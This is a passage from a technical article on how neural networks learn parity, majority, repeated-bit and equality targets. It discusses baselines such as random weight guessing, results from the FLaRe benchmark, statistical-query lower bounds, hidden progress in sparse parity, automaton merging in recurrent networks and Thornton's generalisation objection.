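A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training string, fails on parity. If half of the eight-bit strings are in the training set, almost every test string has a training string one bit away, and that string always has the opposite parity. The classifier therefore gets more than 99% of the test strings wrong, and a score that far below chance can reveal as much about a method as one well above it.

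Another control keeps the inputs and the split but assigns each distinct string a single random label. High training accuracy then shows that the network can memorise a set of this size. Test accuracy should be 50%, since there is no rule to find. If it is higher, some test strings also occur in the training set. A network that memorises perfectly would score about 77% in the example of 200 draws, so the excess over 50% can be used to estimate c.

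The last baseline, random weight guessing, concerns the task more than the data. It repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies the whole training set correctly. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied it to tasks that other researchers were using to promote new training methods for recurrent networks. One was parity on strings of 500 to 600 symbols, with 100 strings for training and 100 for testing.

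Guessing solved it after an average of 2,906 trials with one hidden unit and 2,797 with ten. When the ten hidden units had no connections to themselves, 250 trials were enough. Every network found this way classified all the test strings correctly. Among the published methods, simulated annealing needed about 810,000 trials on strings of only 25 to 50 symbols, and a statistical method still had a 12% error rate after about 3,400 trials on strings of 250 to 500 symbols.

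Luck cannot explain the result. A network that labelled 100 strings by coin toss would get them all right with probability 2^−100, and the chance that at least one of 2,906 attempts would succeed is about 2 × 10^−27. Guessing weights succeeded because roughly one in 2,900 weight settings computes parity. Many combinations of large weights produce the switch that flips at each 1, and their precise values hardly matter.

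Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, recommend guessing as a first test of any benchmark, though not as a way to train networks. But a task that is easy to guess on one architecture may still be a useful test for another, and adding a little random noise to the inputs raised the average for parity to 41,400 trials. For strings of the form 101010…, a close relative of Repeat 01, guessing took 1,511 trials. Recognising strings without three adjacent zeros took 13,833, more than noise-free parity on a recurrent network.

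### What the FLaRe experiments found

Butoi and colleagues compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights. They used 10,000 training examples per language, with lengths from 0 to 40, and 5,010 test examples, with lengths from 0 to 500. Strings of up to 40 symbols make up about 8% of the test set, so a lookup table that guesses on longer strings could score at most about 54%.

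The study uses two validation sets of 1,000 examples each. The short set has the same string lengths as the training set, so the data do not favour any particular way of extending the rule to longer strings, and the result reflects the architecture's inductive bias. The long set includes strings of up to 80 symbols. It influences the step size, the stopping time and which version of a network is kept, so it is better suited to testing whether an architecture can reach a correct solution at all.

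| Target | Validation set | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | short (mean) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Parity | long (best) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority | short (mean) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Majority | long (best) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Repeat 01 | short (mean) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Repeat 01 | long (best) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rows for the two validation sets are not directly comparable, because the short rows give the mean of ten runs with the most successful training objective and the long rows give the best of forty runs. Means for the same objective show no consistent difference between the two sets. The LSTM's mean on parity fell from 0.90 with the short set to 0.75 with the long one, but on Repeat 01 it rose from 0.92 to 0.98. Much of the increase in the long rows therefore comes from picking the best run.

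On parity, the transformers' 0.56 is barely above what the table or a count of the ones could achieve. Yet one of these transformers scored 95.3% on strings of up to 40 symbols that were not in its training or validation data. On the long test it scored 55.9%, about what it would get by guessing on every string longer than 40 symbols. A test restricted to familiar lengths would have made it appear to have nearly mastered parity. Doubling the number of weights did not improve the long-test score.

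The LSTM's mean of 0.90 on parity comes from runs with an additional training objective, in which the network predicts which symbols could come next at each point of a positive string, including whether the string could end there. A string may end exactly when the number of ones so far is odd, so this objective supplies the parity of every prefix. With only the yes/no label for the whole string, the mean was 0.66, although the best run still reached 100%.

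The best transformer's score of 1.00 on majority is rounded up from 0.996. High scores on this target are easier to get than they look, because most of the positives are far from the boundary. A learner that set the cut-off at 53% ones instead of 50% would misclassify about 6% of the positives and none of the negatives, and would score 97%, the same as the transformers' mean.

On Repeat 01, a learner that accepts every positive and every edited negative but rejects every random negative scores about 75%, slightly more than the transformers' mean of 72%. Checking only whether the length is even does about as well, because all the positives have even length and about half of the negatives have odd length.

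Butoi and colleagues measured the best transformer's loss on 50 negative strings for Repeat 01 and for a language of balanced brackets. They compared the loss with each string's distance from the language, which is the smallest number of edits that would make the string positive. The loss was highest near one and two edits, even though the training set contained many such strings. The recurrent networks were almost always right on both languages. A test with only random negatives would not have shown most of this difference between the architectures.

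## Parity and why gradient training finds it hard

In the FLaRe experiments, every architecture had a lower mean score on parity than on majority or Repeat 01. Part of the reason is that gradient descent builds on small improvements, and a parity rule that uses nine of the ten relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance.

### No partial credit

The table compares full parity on three bits with two simpler rules, the parity of the first two bits and the first bit alone.

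| String | Parity of all three bits | Parity of the first two | First bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the simpler rules agrees with the target on exactly four of the eight strings. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, calls such a target statistically neutral, meaning that fixing any one bit to either value leaves the label equal to 1 with probability 0.5. Fixing two bits also leaves the probability at 0.5, because the label still depends on the third.

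The general proof is short if we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1. The parity of a set S of bits is then the product of those bits, which is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number. Multiplying the parity of S by the parity of a different set S′ cancels every bit the two sets share, since (+1)² = (−1)² = 1, and leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the sets. Because the sets differ, there is at least one such bit, so the product is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, and its average is zero. Two different parities are therefore uncorrelated, however much their sets overlap.

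If ten of 100 bits are relevant, there are C(100, 10), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, possible sets of relevant bits. A guess with nine right bits and one wrong one is 50% accurate, the same as a guess with no right bits. Swapping one bit at a time therefore doesn't change a learner's accuracy until the whole set is right.

### What is left in the gradient

Let f(x) be a network's output and y the label, +1 or −1, and take the average of −y·f(x) over all strings as the loss. Its derivative with respect to a weight w is −E[y·g(x)], where E denotes the average and g(x) = ∂f/∂w is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Apart from the sign, this is the correlation between the label and g. (Squared error adds a term that is the same for every possible target.)

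For a single unit that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, g is x₁, x₂ or x₃. On three-bit parity the label is uncorrelated with each of them, so all three derivatives are zero and the weights never change.

With hidden units, g can depend on several bits at once and may correlate with the label. But the N = C(n, k) parities on k of n bits are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with them add up to at most the average of g². If g stays between −1 and 1, the mean squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N. For ten relevant bits out of 100, a typical correlation is no larger than 1/√N, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating a correlation from a batch of a million random examples gives a sampling error of about 0.001, which is about 4,000 times as large.

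### The statistical-query argument

Michael Kearns's statistical-query model turns this observation into a lower bound. In the model, a learner submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. It receives only the average of φ over all inputs, to within a tolerance τ, and never sees individual examples.

Because y is always 1 or −1, every query φ(x, y) equals a(x) + y·b(x), where a is half the sum of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and b is half their difference. The average of a(x) is the same for every target, so only the average of y·b(x), a correlation between the label and b, depends on which bits are relevant.

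The squares of the N possible correlations add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² candidate sets have a correlation larger than τ. For the others, the average of a is an acceptable answer, and a learner that receives it cannot tell those sets apart. One query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and eliminating nearly all of them takes about Nτ² queries. With n = 100, k = 10 and τ = 0.001, that is 17 million queries, each as accurate as an average over a million examples.

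Gradient training resembles this kind of learning, because each step uses a batch average of some function of x and y. The match is not exact, since the errors in a real batch are random, while the argument allows the worst possible errors. Singhal and colleagues prove a bound for training itself by limiting numerical precision. In their model, each iteration selects one weight, draws B fresh examples, rounds each example's derivative to b bits, and moves the weight according to the average. After T iterations the procedure has used q = TB examples. If it achieves an error of at most 1/4 with probability at least 5/6, whichever set is the target, then

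q = Ω(√C(n, k) / 2ᵇ)

where Ω means "at least some constant multiple of".

For n = 100 and k = 10, the square root is about 4.16 million. Leaving the constant aside, the bound is 2.1 million examples for one-bit derivatives, 16,000 for eight bits and 63 for 16 bits. For 32 bits it is less than one example, so it rules nothing out. Even the 16-bit bound is hardly stronger than one from simple counting. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so any learner needs about 44 examples to single out one of 1.7 × 10¹³ sets. Precision matters because a derivative with enough bits can encode an entire training string, and a procedure with access to whole strings can solve the task without relying on averages.

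The bound therefore does not explain why networks fail at ordinary precision. Singhal and colleagues, for example, trained a transformer with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples of parity on ten unknown bits. Training accuracy was 100% at every string length, while test accuracy on strings of 25 to 100 bits was between 49.2% and 50.7%.

At 20 bits, test accuracy was 53.9%, which memorisation alone could explain. The 100,000 random draws cover about 9.1% of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so a lookup table that guesses on unseen strings would score about 54.5% on test strings drawn independently. Here √C(20, 10) is only 430, so the bound is far from ruling out success with 100,000 examples.

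### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the relevant bits with little effort. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it is not. With bits and labels written as 0 and 1 again, each example gives an equation modulo 2:

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ = y

Suppose 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1, because −1 and 1 are the same modulo 2. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the relevant bits are the first and third.

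For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine all the unknowns with a probability of about 99.9%, and the calculation takes on the order of a million elementary operations. If the learner knew that the set had ten members, fewer examples would identify it. With 60 examples, the expected number of wrong ten-bit sets that fit every label is N/2⁶⁰, or 0.000015. But elimination would leave at least 40 unknowns undetermined, and the learner would have to search the remaining solutions for the ten-bit set.

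Elimination combines individual examples exactly, so it also requires every label to be right. One wrong label among 100 independent equations is enough to produce a wrong answer. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Averages are much less sensitive to wrong labels, because the same noise only halves every correlation between the label and a function of the input.

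Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, describe the prevailing belief that, with even a little label noise, any algorithm for learning sparse parity needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. Nobody has proved this, but several cryptographic schemes depend on it. Elimination therefore has its large advantage over gradient training only when labels are clean, as they usually are in experiments on targets with a known rule.

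### Training outside the bound

Singhal and colleagues' bound is on the number of fresh examples, so it does not apply to repeated passes over a fixed training set. Barak and colleagues found that with repeated passes, networks with weight decay can learn sparse parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples, sometimes long after they have fitted the training set.

The bound also applies only if the learner must succeed on every possible set. A network whose starting weights favour one set may learn that set quickly and do badly on the rest. For full parity there is only one set, since C(n, n) = 1, so the bound is trivial. This matters for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position and so cannot easily use some bits and ignore others.

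Zero correlation depends on uniformly random strings. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with probability p, and let μ = 1 − 2p be the average of a bit in the +1/−1 encoding. The covariance between the label and a single bit is then

μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ²) for a relevant bit, and 0 for an irrelevant one.

At p = 1/2 both are zero. At p = 0.05 with k = 10, the covariance for a relevant bit is 0.074. With 10,000 examples the sampling error is about 0.004, so a method that examines one bit at a time can distinguish the ten relevant bits from the other 90. Generating mostly-zero strings therefore makes the task much easier, even though the rule is the same.

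Supplying intermediate results during training also removes the difficulty. The parity of the first j bits is the XOR of bit j and the parity of the first j − 1 bits. If training supplies every running parity, the learner only has to solve a series of two-bit XORs instead of parity on all n bits at once. The extra training objective that helped the LSTM in FLaRe supplied information of this kind.

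Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, prove a similar result for a transformer with a single attention layer. Their model uses chain of thought, which means it generates intermediate results and reads them back as input. They show that it learns to solve parity by gradient descent if training supplies the correct intermediate results and includes a second task, even pairs.

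In even pairs, the model must decide whether the number of places where neighbouring symbols differ is even. That is true exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, so the task amounts to XOR on two bits. A transformer trained only on even pairs can also solve parity without further training if it works through the string in steps. The proof that training converges on even pairs assumes a training set that contains every string of each length, so it does not address generalisation to unseen strings.

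### Hidden progress on small sparse parities

In 2022, Barak and colleagues published experiments on small cases that ruled out the idea that gradient descent finds a parity by luck, with the weights wandering until they hit on the right set. They trained networks on fresh random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. The 15 main designs ranged from multilayer perceptrons with up to 1,000 hidden units to a single unit with a sine function. For every combination of design, batch size, loss function and type of starting weights, at least one step size gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs.

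Most training curves stayed at chance for a long time and then improved suddenly. None of a million runs finished almost immediately, though some should have if training were a random search, where every attempt has the same chance of success. Widening the network also did not speed up training as much as running many searches in parallel would. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even on different examples, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine how long training takes.

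The gradient does contain information about which bits are relevant. For example, suppose a unit that replaces negative sums with zero has five inputs in the +1/−1 encoding, all its weights equal 1, and the target is the parity of the first two bits. With the loss −y·f(x), the derivative averaged over all 32 strings is −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. One step of gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, although a single unit of this type cannot compute the target.

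Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these derivatives a Fourier gap. For this starting point and an even k, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). Their proof for multilayer perceptrons uses batches so large that a single step is enough to identify the right bits. Their experiments also succeeded with small batches, down to one example, which the proof does not cover.

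A second, idealised network shows why accuracy can stay flat while the weights improve. It splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, computes a weighted sum over each block, and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact gradient, each irrelevant weight stays at 1, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. For k = 3 this gives dw/dt = w², whose solution is w = 1/(1 − t). The table applies this solution to three blocks of 100 bits. In each block, the 99 irrelevant bits add a random term to the sum, with a standard deviation of about 10.

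| Time t | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | nearly 100% |

By t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but a test on 10,000 strings could not distinguish the network from random guessing. Barak and colleagues prove that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the blocks grow. In their ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily during the plateau, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

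Large cases remain impractical even when training makes steady progress. In these experiments, the number of steps began to grow faster than a fixed power of n as n increased. The hardest case in the main set of experiments had four relevant bits out of 30, which gives C(30, 4) = 27,405 possible sets. Ten relevant bits out of 100 give more than 600 million times as many. Singhal and colleagues' networks later failed at that size, but they were trained on a fixed set of examples and not a stream of fresh ones. Given both differences, their failures are therefore consistent with the 2022 successes.

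### Streaming parity

Recurrent networks can learn full parity and apply it to strings of practically any length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained one with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten bits and tested it on strings of up to 10,000 bits. At first the training error fell while the error on longer strings stayed the same. Then the error dropped for all lengths at once.

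To see what had changed, van Rossem and Saxe extracted a finite automaton from the network after each pass through the data. They treated the vector of hidden activations after each string as a state, and recorded which state the network moved to when it read another 0 or 1. If two strings lead to the same vector, the network will treat them identically whatever bits follow, so they count as one state.

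Early in training the automaton had few states and its outputs were arbitrary. It then expanded into a tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to a lookup table. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The automaton was now finite, and the network generalised to every length tested. The automaton still had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity.

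Gradient descent can favour merging even though the loss contains no reward for it. Suppose that two strings should have the same label and that the output is already right for one of them. Moving the hidden vector of the other string towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer, because nearby vectors produce nearby outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model of two such vectors predicts a merger if the strings require the same label after every continuation in the training data, and if

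K < R · G^(c − m)

Here m is the length of the shorter string, R the number of continuations, c the length of the shortest continuation, K a constant that depends on the network, and G the average factor by which one step of the untrained network scales distances between hidden vectors. Small starting weights make G less than 1. The right-hand side then increases with m and R, so mergers should begin with longer strings and require enough data. Shorter strings may keep separate states, which accounts for the redundant states.

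The experiments broadly agreed. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same labels after every continuation, and mergers began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights, every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on 100-bit strings switched abruptly between 50% and 100% as these settings changed. Some eligible pairs did not merge, possibly because they never came close to each other. Tasks based on randomly generated automata gave similar results. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, the hidden vectors showed no clear merging, although the attention patterns did.

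Merging also explains why these networks did not break down just beyond their training lengths, whereas Lan and colleagues' LSTM did when its count drifted. A network that returns to the same few hidden vectors has no growing count in which errors can accumulate. These networks also had two advantages over one that must learn sparse parity from long random strings: they used the same weights at each position, and their training set included strings of one and two bits, for which the rule is easy to find.

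### Thornton's objection and the replies

Thornton objected in 1995 that researchers had credited backpropagation with solving parity based on runs that trained on every string. Thornton trained networks with 3 to 80 hidden units on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings and tested them on the one left out. In the runs that fitted the training data, the error on the missing string was much worse than chance. *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation* (Thornton, 1996) adds that C4.5, a method for building decision trees, got the missing string wrong whichever of the 16 was left out.

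As with the nearest-neighbour classifier, the cause is that any learner that expects similar inputs to have similar labels does badly on parity. Suppose that the missing string is 0000, whose label is 0. Of the seven training strings that share its first bit, four have the label 1. Of the three that share its first two bits, two have the label 1, and so does 0001, the only one that shares its first three. The proportion with the wrong label therefore rises as the training strings share more leading bits with the missing one. Removing 0000 creates this pattern, because in the full table each of these groups has equal numbers of 0 and 1 labels.

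Thornton argued that the difficulty extends beyond parity, because rules about relations between inputs, as opposed to particular input values, also tend to be nearly neutral. One of his examples has 16 everyday statements, such as "person consumes electricity", with yes/no labels that follow the same arithmetic as parity. C4.5 again failed on every missing case, and backpropagation scored about 50%. When each word had its own input, however, backpropagation reliably got the missing case right with only two hidden units. The same change of encoding did not help with four-bit parity. In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) argue more generally that some regularities become statistically visible only after a systematic recoding of the data.

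In reply, *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998) argues that the test does not measure generalisation, and that failures on parity support no conclusion about backpropagation or learning in general because different algorithms fail in different ways. Labels for 15 of the 16 strings leave two possible functions, and the data alone favour neither. But the same is true of any unseen input, and experiments with known targets are meant to detect a preference for the shorter rule. The better criticism is that one missing string out of 16 is a very poor test of this preference.

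In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, Bullinaria chose weights at random instead of using a training algorithm. A network with four hidden units has 25 weights for this task, counting the constants. Finding 20 networks that classified the 15 training strings correctly took 11.8 billion attempts, and all 20 were wrong on the missing string. The bias was therefore present in the typical solution and did not come from backpropagation.

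Bullinaria then required each hidden unit to have the same weight on all four inputs, which left 13 adjustable numbers. With this constraint, 16.3 million attempts produced 20 solutions. He argued that symmetry guarantees the right answer on the missing string. This holds for 14 of the 16 possible missing strings, because the network's output depends only on the number of ones and at least one training string has the same number. Symmetry alone does not determine the answer for 0000 or 1111, since no other string has the same number of ones.

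He also thought parity on six or more bits would be a fairer test, because the smallest network for it has fewer weights than there are training strings. For six bits, counted the same way, a network with six hidden units has 49 weights, and 63 strings remain for training when one is left out.

Later results contradict the title of Thornton's 1996 paper. The networks of Barak and colleagues and of van Rossem and Saxe learned by backpropagation and classified unseen strings correctly. Bullinaria's symmetry constraint helps explain why random guessing worked so well for Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, whose recurrent networks used the same weights at every position.

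## Threshold and repeated-bit detection as the easy comparison

Threshold targets and full parity both depend on the number of ones in the string, but threshold targets are far easier to learn. As the number of ones goes from 0 to 100, the majority label changes once, between 50 and 51, while the parity label changes 100 times. One unit with equal weights computes majority. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 99 hidden units to compute parity, even if its input is the count itself, for the same reason that it needs 254 to separate odd from even integers up to 255.

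### Partial credit from every bit

In uniformly random strings of 100 bits, any single bit matches the majority label about 54% of the time. In the +1/−1 encoding, this is a correlation of 0.08, whereas the correlation between any single bit and parity is exactly zero. A sample of 10,000 strings estimates each correlation to within about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect each bit's contribution to the majority label separately.

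A learner that uses the estimated correlations as weights agrees with majority on about 88% of new strings after 1,000 examples and on about 96% after 10,000. Each improvement in the weights raises the score a little, which never happens with parity. A score of 96% therefore does not show that the learner weights all the bits equally, as the majority rule does.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that the same method finds a majority function on unknown positions. If 11 of 100 bits are relevant, each has a correlation of 0.246 with the label, and the other 89 have none. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error in each correlation is about 0.03, so the relevant bits are easy to identify.

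*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a more general version, the low-degree algorithm. It estimates the label's correlation with the parity of every small set of bits and adds those parities up, weighted by their correlations. For three bits in the +1/−1 encoding, the full sum for majority is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

Dropping the last term never changes the sign, so the single-bit terms are enough to determine it. For three-bit parity, the sum is just x₁x₂x₃, so an algorithm limited to sets of one or two bits finds only zero coefficients.

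*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) claims the opposite for gradient training. Its theorem concerns the majority of k unknown positions out of d, where k is a fixed share of d. It states that the mean squared error after training is 1 or just below, and a constant output of 0 would have an error of 1. The theorem cannot be right as stated. If k is half of d, the majority of all d bits agrees with the hidden majority on about 75% of long strings, whichever positions are relevant. A model that outputs +1/2 or −1/2 to match the overall majority therefore has an error of about 0.75 without any training.

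Majority labels are also stable when the input changes slightly. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings whose label can change when one bit is flipped. At 100 bits, these are the strings with 50 or 51 ones, about 16% of the total. If each bit flips independently with probability 1%, the majority label changes about 5% of the time. For parity on k bits, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the correlation between the old and new labels as (1 − 2η)ᵏ, where η is the probability that each bit flips. With η = 1% and k = 100, the correlation is 0.13, so the label changes 43% of the time. A learner biased towards giving similar strings the same label therefore does well on majority, although the same bias caused errors on parity.

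### Sampling by the number of ones

Uniform sampling works for majority but not for most other thresholds. Only 2.8% of 100-bit strings have 60 or more ones, so with a threshold of 60, a learner that always answers 0 scores 97.2%. Making half of the examples positive lowers that score to 50%. But if the negatives are random strings with fewer than 60 ones, most of them have far fewer, and a learner that sets the cut-off at 56 still scores 94%.

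Uniform sampling of 100-bit strings produces mostly difficult cases for majority, since 73% of the strings have between 45 and 55 ones. Other ways of sampling can make the task so easy that a few bits are enough to get the answer. The table shows how often one bit, or the majority of five bits, matches the majority of all 100.

| Number of ones in the 100-bit strings | One bit | Five bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
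| As in uniformly random strings | 54% | 58% |
| Every number from 0 to 100 equally often | 75% | 85% |
| 20 or 80, equally often | 80% | 95% |
| 50 or 51, equally often | 50.5% | 51% |

To control the difficulty, the experimenter can first pick a number of ones, m, and then place them at m random positions. Few strings have a very small or very large m, so sampling these values often produces duplicates. If every m from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a set of 10,000 examples includes about 99 copies of the all-zeros string, and a split that ignores duplicates will probably put copies in both the training and test sets.

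Accuracy is then best reported separately for each m. If a learner has found a threshold of 60, its share of "yes" answers jumps from 0 at m = 59 to 1 at m = 60. If it reads only a few bits, the share rises gradually over the whole range.

### The meanings of "repeated bit"

"Contains a repeated bit" can mean several things. If it means that some value occurs twice, every string of three or more bits is positive. If it means that two neighbouring bits are equal, only the two alternating strings of any given length, 0101… and 1010…, are negative, so the target is almost constant. The table counts the positive strings for this reading and four others.

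| Label is 1 when | Positives at 8 bits | Positives at 16 bits | Bits to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two neighbouring bits are equal | 254 (99.2%) | 65,534 (99.997%) | neighbours |
| two ones are adjacent | 201 (78.5%) | 62,952 (96.1%) | neighbours |
| three ones are adjacent | 107 (41.8%) | 46,023 (70.2%) | a window of three |
| the motif 10101010 occurs | 1 (0.4%) | 1,856 (2.8%) | a window of eight |
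| the second half repeats the first | 16 (6.3%) | 256 (0.4%) | positions half the string apart |

The base rate depends on string length, which can distort a test of length generalisation. When the task is to detect two adjacent ones, 55 of 256 strings are negative at length 8 and 2,584 of 65,536 at length 16. The accuracy of a learner that always answers 1 therefore rises from 78.5% to 96.1%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate, but a learner can still score well by using a shortcut. Strings without adjacent ones tend to contain few ones. At eight bits, a learner that answers 1 for any string with at least four ones correctly labels 158 of the 201 positives and 50 of the 55 negatives, a balanced accuracy of 85%, without checking which bits are adjacent. Using pairs such as 10100100 and 11000100, which have the same number of ones but different labels, removes this shortcut.

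The first four targets in the table need only a local window. An automaton needs three states to detect adjacent ones in a string of any length: "last bit 0", "last bit 1" and "pair found". Motif detection, as Singhal and colleagues define it, is the task of deciding whether a fixed pattern occurs at any position. Longer strings add positions to check without enlarging the window.

Whole-string repetition, often written ww, is a different kind of task because the distance between compared bits grows with the string. Bit 1 must equal bit n/2 + 1, bit 2 must equal bit n/2 + 2, and so on. After reading the first half of a 16-bit string, an automaton needs a separate state for each of the 256 possible halves. Longer strings need more states, so no finite automaton can recognise ww at every length.

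Hard negatives for ww can also create a shortcut. Every string of the form ww has an even number of ones, and flipping one bit makes it odd. If every negative is a positive with one flipped bit, full parity scores 100% on the test without comparing the halves. Singhal and colleagues' palindrome task has this property at even lengths, because each negative is a palindrome with one bit flipped in its first half. Gradient training is unlikely to find a parity shortcut, but a search over short programs could. Flipping two bits in half of the negatives would reduce the shortcut's score to 75%.

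Butoi and colleagues include a version with a separator, w#w, in FLaRe. The best scores were 0.95 for both recurrent networks and 0.86 for the transformer, but a learner could reach these scores without comparing distant positions. Random negatives almost never have exactly one separator in the middle, and most edits to a positive string also break this format. A learner that checked only the format would score about 0.96, assuming that insertions, replacements and deletions are equally common. On binary addition, where the format gives similar help, Butoi and colleagues found that the recurrent networks' only errors were on negatives with the right format and the wrong sum.

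### Equality and same-different experiments

Testing whether a string has the form ww means testing whether its two halves are equal. If the halves represent integers u and v, then u ≥ v is a threshold on a weighted sum of the bits, and u = v holds exactly when u ≥ v and v ≥ u. A network therefore needs only two threshold units and a third to combine them.

Kopparti and Weyde's plain networks stayed close to chance on equality. Widening the hidden layer did not help, and using five hidden layers raised accuracy on three-bit vectors to only 61%. On ten-bit vectors, training on 95% of the data raised accuracy to at most 68%.

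Kopparti and Weyde also tested whether the networks failed because the test vectors were new. They put every test vector into the training set as part of an unequal pair, and accuracy stayed at 50%. But a network that had learned to associate those vectors with "unequal" would also score 50% on a balanced test, so the result does not settle the question.

In the same study, plain networks scored 75% and 77% on the two threshold targets, u ≥ v and "at least three ones", compared with 51% on parity. The base rate may explain part of the gap. Several of the other experiments used three-bit vectors, and 66% of all pairs of that size have at least three ones in total.

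*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that a plain multilayer perceptron can learn equality from very few symbols. The network receives two symbols, each a list of d random numbers, and must decide whether they are the same. It trains on pairs drawn from a fixed set of L symbols, and half of the pairs match. Every test pair uses new symbols.

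The main variable is how much the hidden weights change during training. They change substantially in "rich" learning but barely move from their random starting values in "lazy" learning, where the network fits the labels with nearly fixed features. Tong and Pehlevan control the amount of change with a scale factor on the output and a matching step size.

A hand-built network with four hidden units shows what a solution can look like. For symbols z and z′ it computes

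|s(z + z′)| − ρ|s(z − z′)|

where s adds up the numbers in a list and ρ is a large constant. If the symbols are equal, the second term is zero and the result is positive. If they are unrelated, the two sums have the same distribution, so a large ρ usually makes the result negative. With ρ = 10 the network is right on 94% of different pairs. Rich training produced hidden weights of this kind. Units that favoured "same" had matching weights on the two symbols, and units that favoured "different" had opposite ones.

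Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula for rich networks predicts an accuracy of 75% with two training symbols, 91% with three and 97% with five, regardless of d. Their simulations agreed closely. For lazy networks, they prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks as L/d² grows, so the number of symbols needed may rise as fast as d², which is 4,096 when d = 64.

Rich learning also helped on images of random bit patterns and of shapes made from five squares. On pairs of photographs, where "same" meant in the same category, richer networks generally did better, except that the richest network did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that this network may have overfitted the limited set of images.

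These results suggest that the failures on bit vectors came from the training rather than from a limit of plain networks, although the two studies also differ in their inputs and network sizes. Neither study tests exact equality very strictly, because the unequal pairs are mostly unrelated. Two random ten-bit vectors differ in five places on average, so a rough measure of similarity can tell them from equal pairs. The hand-built network would also fail on bits, because it compares only the sums of the two lists, and two random eight-bit vectors have the same number of ones about 20% of the time. Testing pairs that differ in one bit, or in the order of two bits, would show whether a trained network has the same weakness.

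### Using the easy targets as controls

Threshold targets are most useful alongside parity on the same strings. Suppose 100-bit strings have between 56 and 63 ones, with each count equally likely. Half of them reach a threshold of 60, half have an odd number of ones, and the two labels are independent. The experimenter can then train the same network on each target, changing only the labels. If it fails on both, the encoding, the step size or the code may be at fault. If it learns the threshold but fails on parity, those explanations become much less likely, and the difficulty lies in the parity target.

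Success on the threshold alone says little about whether a learner can find a rule that gives no partial credit.

A network that detects adjacent ones may also not have learned a general rule. A multilayer perceptron has separate weights for each position, so it can learn a separate detector for each neighbouring pair of bits. Random training strings contain adjacent ones at every position, so a random test set cannot distinguish these detectors from a single rule that applies everywhere. A stricter split would allow adjacent ones only in the first half of the training strings and test on strings where they occur only in the second half. A recurrent network may pass this test because it reuses the same weights at every position, but the perceptron would have no examples of adjacent ones in the second half to learn from.

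## Primality and the small-divisor shortcut

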